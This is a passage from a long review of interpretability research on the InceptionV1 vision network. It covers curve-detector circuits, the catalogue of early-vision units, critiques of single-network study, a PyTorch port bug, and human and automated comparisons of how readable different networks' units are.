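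$$z_\theta(x,y)=b_\theta+\sum_{\varphi}\sum_{u,v}W_{\varphi\theta}(u,v)\,e_\varphi(x+u,\,y+v)$$

When $\varphi$ is close to $\theta$, the positive weights in the grid form the shape of the arc. If the two angles differ slightly, the weights are often larger towards one end, where the early detector fits the arc better. When $\varphi$ is opposite $\theta$, the weights along the arc are negative.

The negative weights matter because edges alone cannot distinguish opposite curves. An arch and a bowl are both horizontal in the middle, so a unit that only added up horizontal edges there would respond to either. The early detectors in mixed3a still respond weakly to curves rotated 180 degrees from the ones they detect. These weak responses, which the team called echoes, are absent from the mixed3b units.

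A made-up example shows how inhibition could remove them. Suppose an early detector has an activation of 10 for an arch and 2 for a bowl, and the opposite detector has 2 for an arch and 10 for a bowl. If a later unit gives the first a weight of +1 and the second a weight of −1, an arch produces 10 − 2 = 8. A bowl produces 2 − 10 = −8, which the ReLU turns into zero. The later unit responds only to the arch, even though both of its inputs respond to both shapes.

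The same pattern of weights recurs for each of the other angles, rotated to match, so anyone who understands one detector understands most of the family. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), which he called a rough note, Olah estimated that this kind of symmetry can make early circuits as much as 50 times simpler. Symmetry doesn't account for everything, because the curve detectors also have many small weights from other units, and Olah and colleagues say they do not understand what these are for.

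### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

People easily find stories in complicated data, including diagrams of weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) therefore set themselves a harder test, which was to build a set of curve detectors without training a network. Olah wrote the first version and Cammarata extended it, working from their understanding of InceptionV1's method rather than copying its weights. A small Python program set the weights for hundreds of units across five layers, ending in curve detectors. This is the 50,000-parameter circuit that Olah mentioned in his 2021 podcast interview.

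Cammarata and colleagues compared the handmade and natural curve detectors by showing both the same drawn curves and mapping each unit's response across a range of radii and angles. They describe the handmade units as approximating the natural ones. The match is closest for clean curves on plain backgrounds, which are what the theory covers. The handmade detectors are much less robust to colour and texture than the trained ones. According to *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, the team also spliced its handmade section into a model.

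The rebuilt circuit shows that the method the researchers described is enough to detect curves. If they had misread the role of the lines or the opposing curves, the copies would probably have responded to the wrong things. The rebuilt circuit doesn't prove that the trained network works exactly this way, since different weights can produce similar responses. But the researchers had first found the same pattern in the trained weights, and the two results support each other. The failures with colour and texture also suggest what some of the small, unexplained weights may be doing.

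### Whether the effort was worth it

The team expected to understand the curve family in a week, but it took months. The family's ten units make up less than 1% of early vision and a far smaller share of the whole network. At that pace, studying all of InceptionV1 would be impractical, and studying a larger model even more so.

The team replied that it had spent most of the time confirming and refining what it had understood at first glance. It said that a feature visualization and a set of dataset examples would show the main function of most units in seconds. On this view, the curve study checked the quick method against a slow one and found that they agreed. This is a reasonable use of a detailed study, but one family of units is a small sample, and the team chose curves partly because they were easy to test.

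Quick impressions can also be wrong. Unit 406 in mixed4a looks like a detector for upward-facing curves that oddly also responds at two other angles. Its dataset examples suggest that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from the side, so "tilted-circle detector" is a better description. The team presented this as a case where interpretation is partly subjective.

As in biology, close study is also worthwhile because it turns up things nobody was looking for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen units in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. Nobody expected them. The researchers came across them while working through the early layers systematically, and at first found them confusing. Curve detectors are a weaker example because neuroscientists had already found them in animals, so a sceptic could say that the researchers found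 them in InceptionV1 because they expected to.

High-low frequency detectors make sense because the subject of many photographs is in focus and the background is blurred, so a change from fine detail to smoothness often marks the edge of an object. Units in mixed3b that detect object boundaries use these detectors as one of their main inputs. Olah and colleagues found that all seven kinds of evidence could be adapted to high-low frequency detectors. This makes it harder to argue that the methods only find what a person already has in mind.

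### A shared map of early vision

When research groups study the same network, one group's results save the others work. The clearest example is the classification of all 1,056 units in early vision. It grew out of Olah's attempt to spend at least a little time thinking about every unit in InceptionV1. The team sorted the units into families, gave each one a picture and released the lists as files that anyone could download.

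| Layer | Units | Some of the families and features |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Edges at various angles, contrasts between colours |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Edges regardless of which side is dark |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines, tiny curves, corners, simple textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | Early curves, high-low frequency, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| mixed3b | 480 | Full curves, spirals, object boundaries, parted fur, eyes, crude small heads |

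A convolutional network makes such a catalogue feasible because it uses the same weights at every position. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* compares the roughly 1,000 units of early vision with about 150 million neurons in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex. Sharing weights often reduces the number of distinct units in these layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. Researchers can also record, without noise, every unit's response to millions of images.

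The classification is open to criticism because people made it partly by eye. Two researchers might have grouped the same units differently, and an attractive set of pictures can make a weak category look solid. The team largely agreed, describing the families as ad hoc and human-made. It suspected that some were real, but said it had included many others for convenience or had little confidence in them. It had studied some units enough to fill an article and others for only a few minutes, and many units in mixed3b had no simple description. The team left open whether the families reflected real divisions in the network or were just helpful to people.

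The team had two arguments for publishing anyway. One was historical precedent, since biologists classified species long before they had a theory of evolution, and Mendeleev arranged the elements before anyone could explain the pattern. The other was that automatic labelling had problems of its own. The team compared its families with those of Network Dissection, a method that labels each unit with the concept from an annotated image set that best matches its activity. In mixed3b, this method often chose objects that such an early layer probably couldn't detect. For example, it matched unit 372 with cats, when the unit seemed to detect whiskers pointing left.

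The classification is most useful as a list of hypotheses. Olah's figure of about 80% coverage in early vision measures how much the team believed it understood, and only a small fraction of the units have been tested nearly as thoroughly as the curve family. The team let readers click on any unit and see its weights to the 50 units most strongly connected to it in the layers before and after, so anyone who suspected that the published circuits were hand-picked could look at others.

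### Claims that later teams could retest

Researchers who share a network can also identify exactly which neurons a claim is about. OpenAI, for example, described a car detector in mixed4c and the wheel and window detectors that feed it. Anyone with the same trained weights can test such a claim.

Four years after Olah and colleagues described the car circuit, a different team tested it with a different method. The original researchers had found the car detector and then looked for the units in the previous layer with the largest weights to it. These were the wheel and window detectors and unit 491, which responds to car bodies. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, instead measured how much units influenced one another on real photographs. For unit $m$ in one layer and unit $n$ in the next, they calculated

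$$s_{mn}=\operatorname{mean}_{x}\left(|a_m(x)|\,\frac{\partial \lVert a_n(x)\rVert}{\partial a_m}\right)$$

where $x$ runs over a set of images. The score is high when unit $m$ is active and a small change in it would strongly affect unit $n$. Their program selected the five units in each layer with the highest total scores, then went back and forth through the layers, revising the selection until it stopped changing.

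The program found all four units of the published circuit using 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars. This is good support for the original claim, since the program worked from the photographs alone, without the earlier team's labels. It also found more car-detecting units in all three layers it examined, so the hand-drawn circuit was correct but incomplete.

A second experiment by Rajaram and colleagues was less favourable to the older method. They retrained InceptionV1 on composite images, each showing objects from two categories, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas. They then cut the connections of the units that seemed to represent one of the two. Cutting units chosen by their influence score greatly reduced the network's accuracy on images containing that object, while cutting units chosen by the size of their weights had a negligible effect, about the same as cutting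 units at random. The test covered only the last three layers of a retrained network, so it doesn't overturn the earlier analysis of curves, which several other kinds of evidence supported. But it suggests that large weights alone are a poor guide to which units matter in the later layers.

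## The case against relying on one network

Critics have given several reasons why even a correct account of InceptionV1 may be a poor guide to other networks. Some also doubt that studying single units closely produces reliable or useful knowledge about any network.

### A network chosen because it reads easily

The selection argument starts from the statement in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that InceptionV1's units seem unusually meaningful. If so, networks differ in how readable they are, and InceptionV1 is among the more readable ones. Researchers who kept studying it for that reason learned how readable a network can be, but most networks may be much less readable. Whatever makes its units easy to read could also affect which features it learns, in which case those features would be unusual too.

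In *Model systems in developmental biology* (1995), the biologist Jessica Bolker made a similar argument about animals. Developmental biologists choose species for practical reasons, but the traits that make a species practical tend to come with other traits. The resulting sample is "not merely small, but biased in particular ways". It favours species that develop quickly and whose development is highly canalized, meaning that embryos develop in much the same way despite differences in their genes or surroundings. Such embryos are convenient in a laboratory, but a biologist who studied only them could easily underestimate how much surroundings affect development in other species. Similarly, if InceptionV1 keeps more of its features in single units than most networks do, researchers who rely on it could underestimate how common superposition is.

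In 1929, the physiologist August Krogh stated the principle that for many problems, some animal is the most convenient one to study. The squid, for example, has a nerve fibre large enough for electrical measurements that were much harder in other animals. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on model organisms, biologists don't usually generalize from such animals as they do from flies or mice. The entry also cites Hardalupas's argument that deep neural networks used to study minds belong with Krogh's animals, since it is unclear which other systems the networks represent.

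Bolker later left more room for standard species, arguing in *Model species in evo-devo* (2014) that the power of a model depends on the question and that standard and newer species have complementary roles. In *The choice of model organisms in evo-devo*, Jenner and Wills credit the standard species with a crucial part in establishing evo-devo, the study of how development evolves, though the field later needed a more balanced selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Developmental Biology* adds that laboratory manipulation can also make an organism more representative, and says this possibility has been largely overlooked.

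For InceptionV1, the selection argument matters a great deal to estimates of how many units in a typical network are readable, but it hardly affects the claim that readable units exist. The argument also assumes that the researchers' impression of the network's readability was correct, which experiments with human participants have since tested. Any selection for readability happened when researchers decided to keep using the network, not when Mordvintsev first chose it.

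### Tools fitted to the network

Researchers may also have fitted their tools to InceptionV1. Feature visualization has settings, such as the number of optimization steps, and for years people judged their choice of settings mainly by the pictures they got from this one network. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the usual values do not carry over well to other networks. Bad settings can make a readable unit look meaningless, so InceptionV1 could seem unusually readable because the tools suit it.

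This explanation partly competes with the selection argument. If good settings account for the clear pictures, InceptionV1 may be an ordinary network, and the bias comes from the settings. Choosing new settings for each network would then remove much of the problem. Several other methods, including dataset examples, drawn curves and reading weights directly, never depended on those settings. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also came with code for trying its techniques on other models.

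The Circuits researchers mostly looked for features in single units, a habit that is harder to change than a setting. This approach works well only if the network stores features that way. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that they make the same assumption in their own comparison of networks. A network that spreads its features over many units would do badly in such a comparison even if it were easy to interpret with a different method.

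### Thin evidence that findings carry over

In 2020 Olah and colleagues described their evidence for universality as "anecdotal". They had seen a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, in several other networks. They suspected that universality was true, but had not yet done enough comparative work to be confident or to say whether these features were typical.

Earlier researchers had found highly correlated units in different networks. Olah and colleagues did not consider this decisive, because two units can be correlated without detecting the same thing. For example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would often activate on the same photographs. Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to characterize several features thoroughly and then show that the same features form in many networks. To establish that circuits also recur, researchers would have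 to find matching features in several layers of each network and show that the weights between them have the same structure.

The best argument from defenders of InceptionV1 is that nobody can search other networks for a feature without first knowing in detail what it is, and the curve studies provided that detail. This justifies starting with one network, but not assuming that the results apply to others before anyone has looked.

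### Newer kinds of image system

InceptionV1 also differs from the image systems that people now use. The newer models in Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 comparison included ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with 89 million parameters, and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let each patch draw information from all the others. Some were trained on 400 million captioned images. Many people now give photographs to general-purpose chatbots, which can discuss a picture, whereas InceptionV1 chooses one of 1,000 labels for it.

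A network with a different architecture, training data or task could learn different features, so findings about InceptionV1 need to be tested again in each new kind of system. Some methods may not transfer either. A person can read a convolution's weights as a small grid, but in a transformer the influence of one patch on another depends partly on the image, so a fixed grid cannot fully describe the connection.

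Old networks can still be useful for questions that don't concern the latest products. In *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026) used AlexNet, which is older than InceptionV1, as a "model organism" for studying how a visual system separates categories. They removed connections until they had a small circuit for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. These circuits needed 6% of the original network and were 2% more accurate than the whole. Andrade and colleagues hope to derive predictions about biological vision. The network's age matters little for that purpose, but it matters much more for judging whether a current system is safe to use.

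### Claims that are hard to prove wrong

Olah and colleagues had presented circuits as a way to make interpretability falsifiable. Seven months later, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) listed that work among studies that relied too much on intuition. They argued that an attractive picture of a unit gives people a strong feeling of understanding, whether or not the picture is accurate. It encourages them to assume that the picture shows the unit's usual behaviour, that the unit has a distinct role in the network, and that its behaviour is typical of the network.

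To show how the first assumption can fail, they borrowed an example from Ferenc Huszár, which a short calculation makes concrete. Imagine a unit that detects random noise, and suppose it does so by responding more strongly the more probable an image is under a standard normal distribution. For an image $x$ made of $d$ numbers, with zero standing for mid-grey,

$$p(x)\propto e^{-\lVert x\rVert^2/2},\qquad \lVert x\rVert\approx\sqrt{d}\ \text{ for nearly every sample}$$

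Optimization would produce the most probable single image, $x=0$, which is a plain grey square. But an InceptionV1 input has $d = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ numbers, so almost every sample of noise lies at a distance of about 388 from the grey square and looks like static. The grey square would correctly solve the optimization problem but give a misleading idea of what the unit normally detects.

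Leavitt and Morcos also thought that many hypotheses in the field were too weak, and they showed how to improve one in stages.

| Strength | Hypothesis | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Units that detect features are the foundation of how networks function | "Foundation" is too vague to test |
| Weak | If detecting features matters, some units should detect them | Finding such units does not show that they matter |
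| Average | If such units are necessary for the best accuracy, removing them should reduce it | Specifies an experiment and its result |
| Strong | Removing curve units should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the units are; if the network relies more on directions, removing a curve direction should do more damage | Predicts the size of the effect and tests a rival explanation |

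Much of the unit catalogue for InceptionV1 supports only the weak hypothesis. The best work on the network went further by removing a detector for right-facing dog heads to test a prediction about the network's answers. After this critique, the team published a hand-built version of the curve detectors, which tested whether the proposed method was enough to detect curves. It did not measure how much the network depends on curve detectors to recognize round objects, which is what the strong hypothesis is about.

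Leavitt and Morcos supported their doubts about single units with experiments on class selectivity, the degree to which a unit responds more to some categories than to others. They had trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity and found that this selectivity was largely unnecessary and that reducing it could even improve performance. Many categories of object contain curves, so a curve detector can be very selective for curves without being selective for any category. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the curve work than it may seem.

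According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), causal and mechanistic studies now come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard, though their hypotheses are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable. The paper argues that a properly testable claim needs a stable unit of study, predictable effects when someone intervenes, and clear criteria for success or failure.

### Few practical tools

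Interpretability researcher Stephen Casper made a more practical complaint in a series of posts that began with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023). He argued that the main reason to want interpretability is to find problems in AI systems, and that a great deal of research had given engineers few competitive tools. His complaint covered most of the field, including the work on InceptionV1.

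One of Casper's objections was that Olah and colleagues had presented selected circuits without correcting for the number they could have chosen from. A large network has so many units and connections that a researcher who looks for a sensible-looking circuit will probably find one. Between mixed3a and mixed3b alone there are 256 × 480 = 122,880 pairs of units. If one unrelated pair in 10,000 had weights that looked meaningful by chance, a researcher who checked every pair would find about twelve.

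Casper also argued that the tasks were too easy. A person can write a program that detects curves, whereas engineers use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to program. Explanations that take experts months on an easy task are unlikely to be practical for a hard one. Casper proposed judging interpretability tools by whether they help people predict how a system will handle new inputs, control it by editing it, or replace it with something simpler.

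The InceptionV1 researchers had small successes of all three kinds: the baseball patch, the removal of a dog-head detector and the handmade curve detectors. These results are good evidence that the explanations were at least partly right, but they don't show that using the explanations was the best way to accomplish any practical task.

Casper accepted that the curve studies were thorough enough to leave little room for doubt and that exploratory research is necessary, but objected to how much of the field's effort went into exploratory research. Olah and colleagues could reply that useful tools may come only after a long period of basic research, as they often have in biology. That is reasonable, but it doesn't indicate how long to wait.

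### Keeping the network the same

Researchers who share a network have to make sure they are all using the same one. By 2020 this was already hard enough that OpenAI joked about the five versions of InceptionV1. Liv Gorton found a more serious case in May 2024 when checking the copy in Lucent, a PyTorch version of the Lucid library.

The error was in local response normalization, a step that reduces a unit's activation when nearby channels at the same position are also active. The original network, which uses the TensorFlow framework, calculates

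$$b_i=\frac{a_i}{\left(k+\alpha\sum_{j}a_j^2\right)^{\beta}}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of channel $i$ and the sum runs over channels close to it. The network does this twice in its early layers, so a mistake there affects everything that follows. In a proposed correction, *fix parameters for LocalResponseNorm0 and LocalResponseNorm1* (2024), Gorton explained that Lucent had the wrong values for $\alpha$ and $k$ in both places.

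Part of the difficulty is that the two frameworks define $\alpha$ differently. PyTorch divides it by the window size, 10 here, so the original value of 0.0001 has to become 0.001. If somebody copied the number unchanged, with $k=2$, $\beta=0.5$ and a sum of squares of 20,000, PyTorch would divide the activation by $\sqrt{2+0.2}\approx1.48$ instead of $\sqrt{2+2}=2$, making it about 35% too high.

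The faulty copy still worked, so its users had no obvious warning, and there was no trusted PyTorch version to compare it with. Gorton therefore tried to reproduce the published plots of how the curve detectors respond to drawn curves. The results were very different from the published plots with Lucent's original values, but matched them with the corrected values. Anyone who had used the uncorrected copy to check a claim from the Circuits articles could have reached the wrong conclusion.

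The maintainer of Lucent had not worked on it for a long time, which shows the problem with sharing a network that nobody is responsible for maintaining. Biologists have stock centres to maintain their shared organisms. But Gorton could confirm the correction only because earlier researchers had measured the curve detectors so carefully. In a less familiar network, the same error might have lasted much longer.

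### Comparing many networks from the start

Another approach is to compare several networks before studying any of them closely. Li, Yosinski and colleagues did this in *Convergent Learning* (2015), published the same year as DeepDream. They trained four AlexNet-based networks on ImageNet, varying only the random initial weights. The networks had almost the same top-1 accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%, and Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the networks had also learned the same features.

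They showed the same images to two of the networks and calculated how closely the activations of each pair of units rose and fell together. If $X_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in one network and $Y_j$ that of unit $j$ in the same layer of the other, the correlation is

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(X_i-\mathbb{E}X_i)(Y_j-\mathbb{E}Y_j)\big]}{\sigma(X_i)\,\sigma(Y_j)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. For each unit in the first network, they looked for the most closely correlated unit in the second. Many had a nearly perfect partner, but many others did not have one above 0.5.

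| Layer | Units | Share with no partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

These figures give reason to doubt that InceptionV1's units will appear in other networks. Even between networks with the same design, data and task, most units in the later layers had no close counterpart.

However, a unit with no partner in another network may still represent a feature that the other network has. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might use six units for faces where another uses five, so one-to-one matching would leave one of the six without a partner. They therefore tried to predict each unit in one network from a weighted combination of units in the other, with a penalty that kept the combinations small. This worked well in the first two layers, with an average of 4.7 units per combination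 in the first and 2.5 in the second. The two networks seemed to represent much the same information in these layers but to divide it differently among their units. Li and colleagues did not fully understand why predictions for the three later layers were poor even without the penalty.

Correlation can overstate the similarity between networks when fur and dogs appear together, but it can also understate it. Suppose two networks each have ten curve detectors, but those in one prefer angles halfway between those in the other. The correlations might be modest, although a person who looked at both sets would say that the networks had learned the same thing. Someone therefore has to find out what the units detect, which requires the slow work that the Circuits team did on InceptionV1. Li and colleagues also compared only networks of one design and left different architectures to future research.

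So neither approach is enough on its own. Olah and colleagues allowed for "in between worlds" where only some lessons transfer between networks. In that case, it makes sense to study one network closely enough to describe its features exactly, and then look for each feature in other networks. This comparison should come early, before researchers have spent years on features that turn out to exist only in that network.

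### Where the views part

Supporters of close study, their critics and those who prefer to compare networks disagree about several matters that experiments can help to settle:

- Are InceptionV1's units easier to read than those of other networks? The selection argument depends on this.
- Does feature visualization work on other networks once somebody adjusts the settings, and are its pictures accurate even for InceptionV1?
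- Which features and circuits recur when the architecture, the training run or the data changes? The more that recur, the stronger the case for studying one network in depth.
- Are single units the right things to study, or do they hide features that a network spreads over many of them?

Olah and colleagues also disagree with Casper about what interpretability research is for. They would accept a true description of a network as a result in itself, while Casper would ask what an engineer could do with it.

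## Whether InceptionV1 is unusually easy to read

The selection argument depends on the 2018 claim in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that InceptionV1's units are unusually meaningful. In an earlier published comparison of four networks, InceptionV1 had come third.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tried to compare networks without relying on anyone's impression of the pictures. They gathered images in which people had labelled, mostly by outlining, more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, objects and parts of objects. They then treated each unit's response to an image as if it were an outline of one of these concepts.

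For each unit $k$, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. The positions above that level in image $x$, enlarged to the size of the image, form a mask $M_k(x)$. If $L_c(x)$ is the area that people labelled as concept $c$, the unit's score for that concept is the overlap of the two areas divided by their combined area:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

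A unit counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04, which is a low threshold. Suppose a unit's masks cover 1,000 pixels in total, the label "dog" covers 2,000, and the two overlap on 200. The score is 200 / 2,800, or about 0.07, so the unit counts as a dog detector even though four fifths of its masked pixels lie outside the dogs.

Bau and colleagues ranked networks by how many distinct concepts had at least one detector in the last convolutional layer. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by VGG-16, InceptionV1 and AlexNet. Wide layers have an advantage in this count, and AlexNet gained many detectors when the researchers tripled the width of its last convolutional layer. Width may partly explain ResNet-152's first place, since its last layer has 2,048 units, twice as many as InceptionV1's. But VGG-16's last layer has only 512, so width can't explain why it ranked above InceptionV1.

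This evidence against the 2018 claim is not very strong, because it covers one layer per network and a unit scores well only if its concept is in the collection. A detector for curves, or for whiskers pointing left, may not count at all. Bau and colleagues also asked people to check the labels for AlexNet units that people had been able to interpret. The raters accepted 71% of the labels in the fifth layer but only 37% in the first. The method is therefore least reliable in early layers, where the best-understood units of InceptionV1 are.

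Bau and colleagues also compared single units in AlexNet with arbitrary directions. They replaced the 256 units of its last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures, using a rotation that keeps all the information in the layer. The number of detected concepts fell by 80%, so AlexNet's units match human concepts much better than arbitrary directions do. Readable units are therefore not peculiar to InceptionV1.

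Retraining AlexNet from new random weights hardly changed the count, but adding batch normalization, a rescaling step common in later networks, reduced it a lot. InceptionV1 might be more readable than its successors because it predates batch normalization, but ResNet-152 uses batch normalization and still came first.

### Asking people to predict a unit

A more direct test is whether people can predict what a unit will do. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test on InceptionV1, with the same trained weights that Lucid uses. Participants saw two photographs and had to choose the one that activated a certain unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They also saw reference images, which were either real photographs or feature visualizations. Usually, nine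 of these activated the unit very strongly and nine activated it very weakly.

| Reference images | First experiment (10 people) | Second experiment (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, real | 92% | 91% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, synthetic | 82% | 72% |
| One strong, real | not tested | 73% |
| One strong, synthetic | not tested | 64% |
| None | close to 50% | not tested |

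People therefore learned a lot about the units from either kind of image, but more from the photographs. They were also faster with photographs, by an average of 3.7 seconds in the first experiment. Specialists did no better than people without experience of such networks.

Nine units that the researchers had picked because they looked interpretable were only slightly easier to interpret than 36 units drawn at random, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against the suspicion that published pictures show only unusually interpretable units. A sample of nine could miss a moderate difference, but the gap should have been obvious if most units were meaningless.

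The high scores call for some caution. Each pair contained one of the photographs that activated the unit most and one of those that activated it least, so participants only had to tell the extremes apart. Borowski and colleagues report that correct answers often surprised them, which suggests that people can pass the test without being able to describe what the unit detects. They also warn that the test was not designed for comparing networks. On its own, the experiment supports the claim that InceptionV1's units are meaningful, but it does not show whether they are unusual.

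### Nine networks compared

Zimmermann and colleagues adapted the test for that purpose in 2023. Alongside InceptionV1, they chose eight networks that differed from it in particular ways:

- ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201, which are deeper or wider convolutional networks;
- a "robust" ResNet-50, trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input;
- ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network;
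- ViT-B/32, a vision transformer;
- versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 trained with the CLIP method on a far larger set of images.

The study covered 767 units, about 85 per network, and used more than 1,900 participants recruited online. About 30 people judged each unit. Of the more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed the quality checks and went into the analysis.

With real reference images, every network scored about 80%. None was easier to read than InceptionV1, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers scored lower, though most differences between networks were not statistically significant. With synthetic images, the robust ResNet-50 did significantly better than every other network except InceptionV1. For this test, the researchers adjusted the visualization settings for each network and left out the transformers.

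The study tested whether larger networks and datasets make units more readable, and clearly found that they do not. It is less informative about whether InceptionV1 is special, although it can easily be mistaken for evidence of that. The claim that no network is easier to read than InceptionV1 would be true even if all nine were equally readable. InceptionV1 would be exceptional only if it were clearly easier to read than the others.

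In their paper, Zimmermann and colleagues report no practically relevant differences between any of the networks. On their project page, they make the stronger claim that InceptionV1 "is still more interpretable than eight state-of-the-art vision models". That may be true of the averages, but the significance tests don't support it for most pairs.

A study of this size could also have missed a real but modest advantage. The team planned it to detect gaps of about 10 percentage points, the smallest difference they considered relevant in practice. In their pilot, the standard deviation was 15 points. With 84 units per network, the standard error of the difference between two networks is then roughly

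$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2}{84}+\frac{0.15^2}{84}}\approx 0.023$$

The study compares nine networks, which make 36 pairs. After a correction for that many comparisons, a gap would have to be about 7 points to count as significant, so InceptionV1 could be a few points easier to read than most networks and this study could not establish it.

The choice of units may also have favored InceptionV1. Its units came only from the ends of its Inception blocks, as in the earlier experiment, while those of other convolutional networks came from convolutions, normalization layers and the outputs of whole blocks. If some kinds of layer are harder to read than others, the comparison was uneven.

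### Harder pairs of images

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested how well people understood a unit's responses to less extreme images. They kept the same reference images but took the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top, and the weakly activating one from the corresponding point at the low end. This is only a small step down, since an image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 in 100 others do. They repeated the test at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

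Accuracy fell sharply at the first increase in difficulty, and with synthetic reference images it was close to chance. With real reference images, it kept falling as the pairs became harder. Units that were easy in the original test were not reliably easy in the harder ones. People had apparently learned to recognize the images a unit responds to most, without understanding how it responds to more ordinary images.

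The team ran these harder tests on only two networks, ResNet-50 and its CLIP version. Nobody has published a similar human test of InceptionV1, so it might do better or just as badly. The sorting experiment on curve unit 379 gives some reason to expect difficulty, because most of the photographs labelled as curves barely activated it. This matters because circuit analysis depends on how units behave across their whole range.

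### Scoring hundreds of networks by computer

Human tests are too expensive to run on whole networks. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues put the cost of the nine-network study at $12,000 and tried to reproduce it without human participants. Their method replaced participants' judgements with a measure of image similarity, and could score combinations of units as well as single units.

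Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), developed this idea into a score for every unit in a network. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the reference images that activate a unit strongly and weakly, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two photographs to choose between. If $s(q,E)$ is the average similarity of a photograph to a set of reference images, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

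$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[(s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-))-(s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-))\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how confident the choice is. The score for a unit is the average over 20 such tasks. It is high when the strongly activating photograph looks like the strong reference images and the weakly activating one looks like the weak ones.

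The score's correlation with the human results was 0.98 for network averages and 0.80 for single units, where random variation in the human answers would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The researchers used the score to select the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in InceptionV1 and in ResNet-50, and tested people on them. As predicted, people did best on the easy units and worst on the hard ones. The hardest units had an average score of only 0.63 in InceptionV1 and 0.59 in ResNet-50, so both networks contain units that are nearly unreadable by this measure.

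They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, and InceptionV1 came first. This is the best evidence so far for the 2018 claim. It covers all units outside the first and last layers, so it does not depend on a small sample. InceptionV1 also stayed ahead of the other eight networks from the human study when the researchers used less extreme photographs:

| Network | Rank among the nine, most extreme photographs | Rank, less extreme photographs |
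|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | 1 | 1 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 2 | 2 |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 6 |
| WideResNet-50 | 4 | 5 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 5 | 3 |
| DenseNet-201 | 6 | 4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 7 | 7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 8 | 9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 9 | 8 |

The middle of the ranking changes with the difficulty of the test, but InceptionV1 stays at the top and the transformers and ConvNeXt stay at the bottom.

However, InceptionV1's lead in readability is tiny. The averages for all 835 networks fall in a narrow range, from about 0.80 to 0.91. InceptionV1 scored 0.908, one version of ResNet-34 scored 0.904, and a ResNet-50 with a different kind of normalization scored 0.901. That ResNet-50 classifies 81% of ImageNet images correctly on its first guess, compared with 69% for InceptionV1.

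Networks differ mostly in their worst units. The best units in different networks score similarly, at around 0.95, but lower-ranked networks have more units that score badly. Researchers browsing InceptionV1 would have found fewer confusing units than in most other networks, which may be what they noticed in 2018.

Among the 835 networks, more accurate ones tended to have less readable units, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. InceptionV1 is one of the less accurate networks in the set, so one would expect it to score high on readability. Bau and colleagues had found the opposite tendency in 2017, when networks with more object detectors were better at recognizing human actions in photographs. Both results can hold because a layer can detect many different objects and still have many units that people find hard to predict.

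The score also seems to reward simplicity. When Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, its average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. After that first pass, it scored higher than the fully trained InceptionV1. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which are easy to recognize, and later replaces them with more complicated ones. A high score doesn't distinguish units that detect blue from units with meanings such as "floppy ear", which the 2018 claim was about.

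Finally, a network's average score depends on which types of layer it contains. Across the networks, convolutions scored slightly higher than normalization layers, and InceptionV1's lead is also small.

### A flaw in the two-image test

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a problem with the test behind both the human and the automated comparisons. Participants can choose correctly by elimination. If one photograph clearly resembles the weakly activating images, they can pick the other without knowing what the unit detects.

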